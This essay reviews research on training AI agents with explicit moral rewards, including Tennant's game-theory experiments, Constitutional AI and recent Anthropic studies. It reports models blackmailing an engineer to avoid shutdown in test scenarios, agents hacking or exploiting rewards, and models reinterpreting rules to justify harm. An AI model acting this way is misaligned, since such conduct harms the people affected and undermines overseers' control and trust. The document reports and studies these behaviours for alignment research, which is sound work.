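*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* describes tests of nine larger models, released in 2024 and early 2025, in social dilemmas with realistic stories. In one, the model plays the head of a technology company who can gain users by training on data that violates their privacy. The share of moral actions ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. None of the models had received fine-tuning like Tennant's, so the results show a problem for such a method to solve.

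The stories alone raised GPT-4o's cooperation rate from 20.1% in the plain versions of the games to 68.1% in those with a moral setting. Rewording the prompts changed the moral scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. Those prompts described what each action meant, which may have given the models something more stable to respond to than an arbitrary label.

Tennant and her co-authors tried telling the original Gemma model to act as a deontologist or a utilitarian, without any fine-tuning. It failed to produce valid answers, just as it had without the moral instruction, so the test couldn't show whether fine-tuning works better than a written instruction. A more capable model could have allowed a more useful comparison.

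*MoralReason* (2025) questions the evidence for transfer, arguing that the training and test scenarios are too similar to prove that the model generalises. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the final choice, and proposes training the reasoning directly. This second criticism is especially relevant because the prompt forbids the model to explain its choice. Even if the model had written an explanation, it might not have accurately described how the model chose.

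Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, also started from explicit formulas, one for a purely self-interested player and one for a morally motivated player. They calculated the best moves under each in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn, then trained GPT-4o to reproduce those moves through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from correct answers. Their approach keeps the values open to inspection and avoids trial and error, but someone must be able to calculate the right move in advance, whereas Tennant's method only needs a way to score a move after the model has made it.

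A workshop version of Tennant's paper, *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, names training across many diverse environments as the next step. Such training would address the most obvious weakness of the utilitarian experiment. If some training games gave the highest total payoff for mutual defection, a model that always cooperated would lose reward, so it would have to use the payoffs to do well. Varying the names and positions of the actions during training would also make them unreliable as shortcuts.

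## The case for combining stated principles with learning

Tennant and her co-authors base their experiments on the view that people should state the principles for a moral AI system and the system should learn how to act on them. They favor this combination because they think neither written rules nor learning has worked well enough alone.

### From written rules to inferred values

*Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) placed existing methods on a continuum. At the "top-down" end, designers set rules and constraints in advance, for example in formal logic. At the "bottom-up" end, a system infers unstated values from data. This end includes RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from people's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing.

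Rules give designers control, but they suit only principles that are easy to specify and stay the same over time. Learning works better when preferences are hard to specify, as Tennant and colleagues suspect many moral preferences are. They credit RLHF with making language models less toxic without anyone having to define toxicity for every possible sentence.

Approaches at the bottom-up end have other problems too. A learning agent needs a great deal of experience, and it is hard to build a simulated social world rich enough to supply it. An attacker who can slip examples into the training data may teach the agent to cause harm. The agent may also learn reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want. RLHF doesn't solve reward hacking, and it adds another problem because raters from different cultures can disagree about what is moral.

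Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen recommended a hybrid of principles and learning in 2009, and Tennant and her co-authors take up that proposal. In 2023, they objected that the middle of the continuum between principles and learning was "too sparsely populated".

### Four hybrid methods

The first version of the paper reviewed three methods from that middle ground. By January 2025, Tennant and her co-authors had renamed it *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents: a Manifesto* and added the fine-tuning of language models with moral rewards, which they had by then tried themselves. They also weakened their claim about reinforcement learning, changing "an effective mechanism" for learning morality to "one effective mechanism".

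The table runs from the most top-down method to the most bottom-up.

| Method | What people write | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained learning** | rules that remove forbidden actions | which remaining action earns most |
| **Moral rewards in games** | a formula that scores each move | a policy, from nothing |
| **Moral rewards for a language model** | a formula that scores each move | a change to its existing behaviour |
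| **Constitutional AI** | principles in ordinary language | how to apply them to any text |

The example of constrained learning is a "normative supervisor" that Neufeld and colleagues built in 2022. Before each move, the supervisor checks the agent's possible actions against a set of norms and allows only those that comply. If no action complies fully, it allows a more relaxed set. The agent then uses Q-learning to learn which of the allowed actions to take.

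In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces human raters with a language model. The model judges another model's replies, or its own, against written principles, and its judgments become the reward for further training. One principle is to choose the reply that is "more ethical and moral". The developers took the principles from the UN's declaration of human rights, technology companies' terms of service and their own preferences.

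Anyone can read these principles, which is their advantage over RLHF. But Tennant and colleagues point out that a principle changes behaviour through a network that people can barely interpret. Their own formulas define the exact reward for each move, but they work only where someone can score the moves.

### Adding a reward learned from users

In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, a position paper for a 2025 workshop, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi are more critical of their own method. They concede that fixed moral rewards are simple and can't adapt to what different users need or prefer, but they still regard transparency and low cost as strengths. So they would keep the fixed rewards and add a reward model learned from users, using both to guide the language model in post-training, the stage after it has learned from a large body of text.

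Whether the agent follows the principle can depend on how the developer combines the two rewards. Suppose the developer adds them, and the reward model has learned that a user wants to win at the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reward model scores moves as the game does, so against a cooperator it gives 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. The deontological penalty of 3 reduces the reward for defecting to 1, and the agent cooperates. But if a stronger user preference made the reward model's scores k times as large, defecting would earn 4k − 3 and cooperating 3k, so the agent would defect despite the principle whenever k was above 3.

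The developer could prevent this by using the principle to remove moves before the reward model scores the rest, as the normative supervisor does. Users would then influence only the choice among the remaining moves. Either way, the learned part brings back some of what Tennant dislikes about RLHF, because nobody writes down the users' values.

### Building morality in early, and verifying it

In her statement for the Future of Life Institute, Tennant argues for building morality in early. The manifesto adds an argument from the philosopher Peter Railton that if an agent learns ethical reasoning together with its other abilities, an attacker may find it hard to remove that reasoning without damaging the rest, a protection that an ethical add-on lacks. Tennant and colleagues also cite 2023 research suggesting that safety fine-tuning may put only a "safety wrapper" around an otherwise unaltered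 model, which would make its effects easy to reverse.

Tennant's language-model experiments and the Roadmap both apply moral rewards to an already trained model, so this moral training could also be a wrapper. It is hard to see how else to use these rewards with a language model, because the model must be able to read and answer a prompt before anyone can score its moves.

Tennant put the question more sharply in the abstract of her January 2026 AAAI workshop talk, asking whether learning is sufficient or whether researchers are "teaching AI to mimic behavior without understanding the stakes". She again proposes a hybrid approach, which she says can produce LLM agents that "internalize moral goals". Her published results don't show this, because the fine-tuned models' choices depended closely on the names and positions of the actions.

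The talk ends with proposals to combine generative AI with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system satisfies a written specification. Such a proof would be easy for the agents in her simplest simulations because, unlike a language model, they have a short list of possible states. The 2023 agents could be in only four states, and the opponent had just cooperated in two of them. If the Q-value for cooperating is higher than the Q-value for defecting in both of those states, the learned policy never breaks the deontological norm.

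Even a successful proof would show only that an agent meets its specification, which could itself be flawed. For example, the deontological agents that sought out exploiters in the 2024 simulations were mostly following their norm, so they would probably have passed verification.

### Who chooses the principles

Someone has to decide which morality the formula expresses. Tennant and colleagues reply that moral preferences vary with culture and politics, and that they show how to implement different frameworks rather than promote any one. That is a fair description of their research, but they offer no procedure for a developer who has to pick a framework.

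They do mention Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public contribute principles, as a promising extension. The Roadmap leaves part of the choice to each user. This works for matters that concern only the user, but it works much less well when an agent's actions affect other people, who have no say in its reward model.

Asking more people may not be enough. According to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the MINT research group's summary of an article by its members Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI all fail to give a system's output enough justification or political legitimacy on controversial questions, where people reasonably disagree. Tennant's transparency argument doesn't solve this problem, because people who can read a principle can more easily object to it but may still have no power to change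 it.

In practice, the developer chooses the values. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out those that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Its credited authors are five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and the acknowledgements thank external reviewers. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution, with Amanda Askell*, the document is 20,000 words long and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

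### Whether a formula can express a moral theory

Reducing utilitarianism to a sum of two scores leaves out most of what utilitarians have written. Tennant and colleagues accept that their rewards simplify morality, but they answer that the great moral theories also simplify human life and have "served the field for centuries". This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a learning agent guided only by a reward can't notice when a principle leads somewhere absurd and stop, as a person who reads Bentham or Kant can.

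The choice of formula can also matter as much as the choice of theory. The manifesto lists several ways to reward fairness, including the equality reward from the 2023 simulations and a reward based on John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing what position they will hold in society. The Rawlsian reward is the lower of the two players' scores. The two rewards compare as follows with the payoffs from the 2023 simulations.

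| Outcome | Equality reward | Rawlsian reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 1 | 3 |
| **Only one cooperates** | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 2 |

Both formulas favour matching the opponent's move, but only the Rawlsian one ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection. With the Rawlsian reward, the equality agents might have defected against each other less often. None of Tennant's simulated agents learned from that reward, although she used the lower of the two players' scores to measure outcomes.

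Kim, Hooker and Donaldson proposed an earlier hybrid with richer principles than Tennant's in *Taking Principles Seriously*. They state deontological principles in quantified modal logic, a formal language for reasoning about what is possible or necessary, and combine them with observed facts. They argue that a system can't get its values from observation alone, because what people do doesn't establish what they ought to do. This argument strengthens Tennant's case against RLHF, which trains models on raters' preferences. But her own deontological reward is limited compared with their hybrid, because it covers one norm and involves no reasoning about it.

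*Normative alignment*, an invited talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, goes further and calls for "normative competence beyond generic reward maximisation". It recommends anchoring agents in "thick" value concepts, such as "cruel", which both describe and evaluate. If the speaker is right, adding more moral objectives to the reward, as Tennant and her co-authors would, won't be enough.

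### Whether an agent can game a stated reward

An agent can exploit a reward even if the designer has written it down. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes how game-playing agents can pursue another kind of intrinsic reward, a bonus for exploring, at the expense of playing the game properly. This bonus has nothing to do with morality, but a moral reward is also a number that the designer adds and the agent tries to increase.

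Tennant and colleagues list reward hacking among the faults of learning, and their main answer, a sensible one, is to test agents in many situations. An explicit reward formula also makes the results easier to interpret. When the deontological agents chose exploiters as partners, the researchers could trace the behaviour to a norm they had defined too narrowly. A learned reward model would have given them no explicit norm to inspect. But they found the loophole only after the agents had used it, and an open-ended task offers far more loopholes than a game with two moves.

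### Evidence from training on written principles

Since 2023, more methods have appeared in the middle of the continuum, and most of them state principles in words. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic would use its new constitution to teach Claude how to think, not only what to do. Research from Anthropic suggests that this difference matters.

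In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude models took an unethical option in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Training it on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%.

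A dataset that looked nothing like the test did better still. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with the constitution. This dataset brought the rate down to about 1% with 3 million tokens (fragments of words), while examples resembling the test took 85 million. Without Claude's final rewrite of the answers to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

These results support Tennant's claim that explicit principles can improve what a system learns. They also suggest that her own fine-tuning taught her model so little because it scored one-word answers without giving reasons for them.

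Some evidence also supports starting early. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs before the usual chat training, and the blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This training still came after the models had learned from most of their text, so the experiments don't test the stronger idea that morality should develop alongside a system's other abilities. Korbak and colleagues came closer to testing this idea in 2023, when they used human preferences to guide language models' initial training on text.

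In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the hybrid idea directly. They trained models on documents about a written specification, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. In one model, misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5%, and neither stage alone came close to that. In a smaller experiment, two models received identical fine-tuning on preferences about cheese. One had first been trained on documents that explained those preferences by affordability, and it later favoured cheaper art and transport. The other had been trained on documents that explained the same preferences as pro-American, and its political opinions became more pro-American.

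Tennant's utilitarian training was similarly ambiguous, because the model earned the same reward whether it always cooperated or maximised total welfare. Documents explaining the utilitarian principle might have steered it towards maximising welfare, but she hasn't tried this.

Li and colleagues also compared rules that came with explanations to bare rules, which are closer to a reward formula. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. In one model, adding explanations cut the rate of such reinterpretation from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%.

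So the best evidence for combining principles with learning comes from the methods least like Tennant's. None of these experiments uses a moral formula as the reward, and they provide little evidence about whether one would work outside simple games. They don't solve the problem of gaming either. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. They add that developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution. Tennant's approach at least starts from that problem, because her experiments use the principle itself as the reward.

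A more awkward result for her argument from transparency comes from *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how each one changed the models' adherence to 66 values. Similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Comparing the models' internal activity as they applied the values raised the correlation to 0.45. The researchers trained the models on example responses and preference pairs, so training with a numerical formula might have different effects. If it doesn't, reading Tennant's formula will show people what she intended, but they will still have to look inside the model or test it to find out what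 else the training changed.
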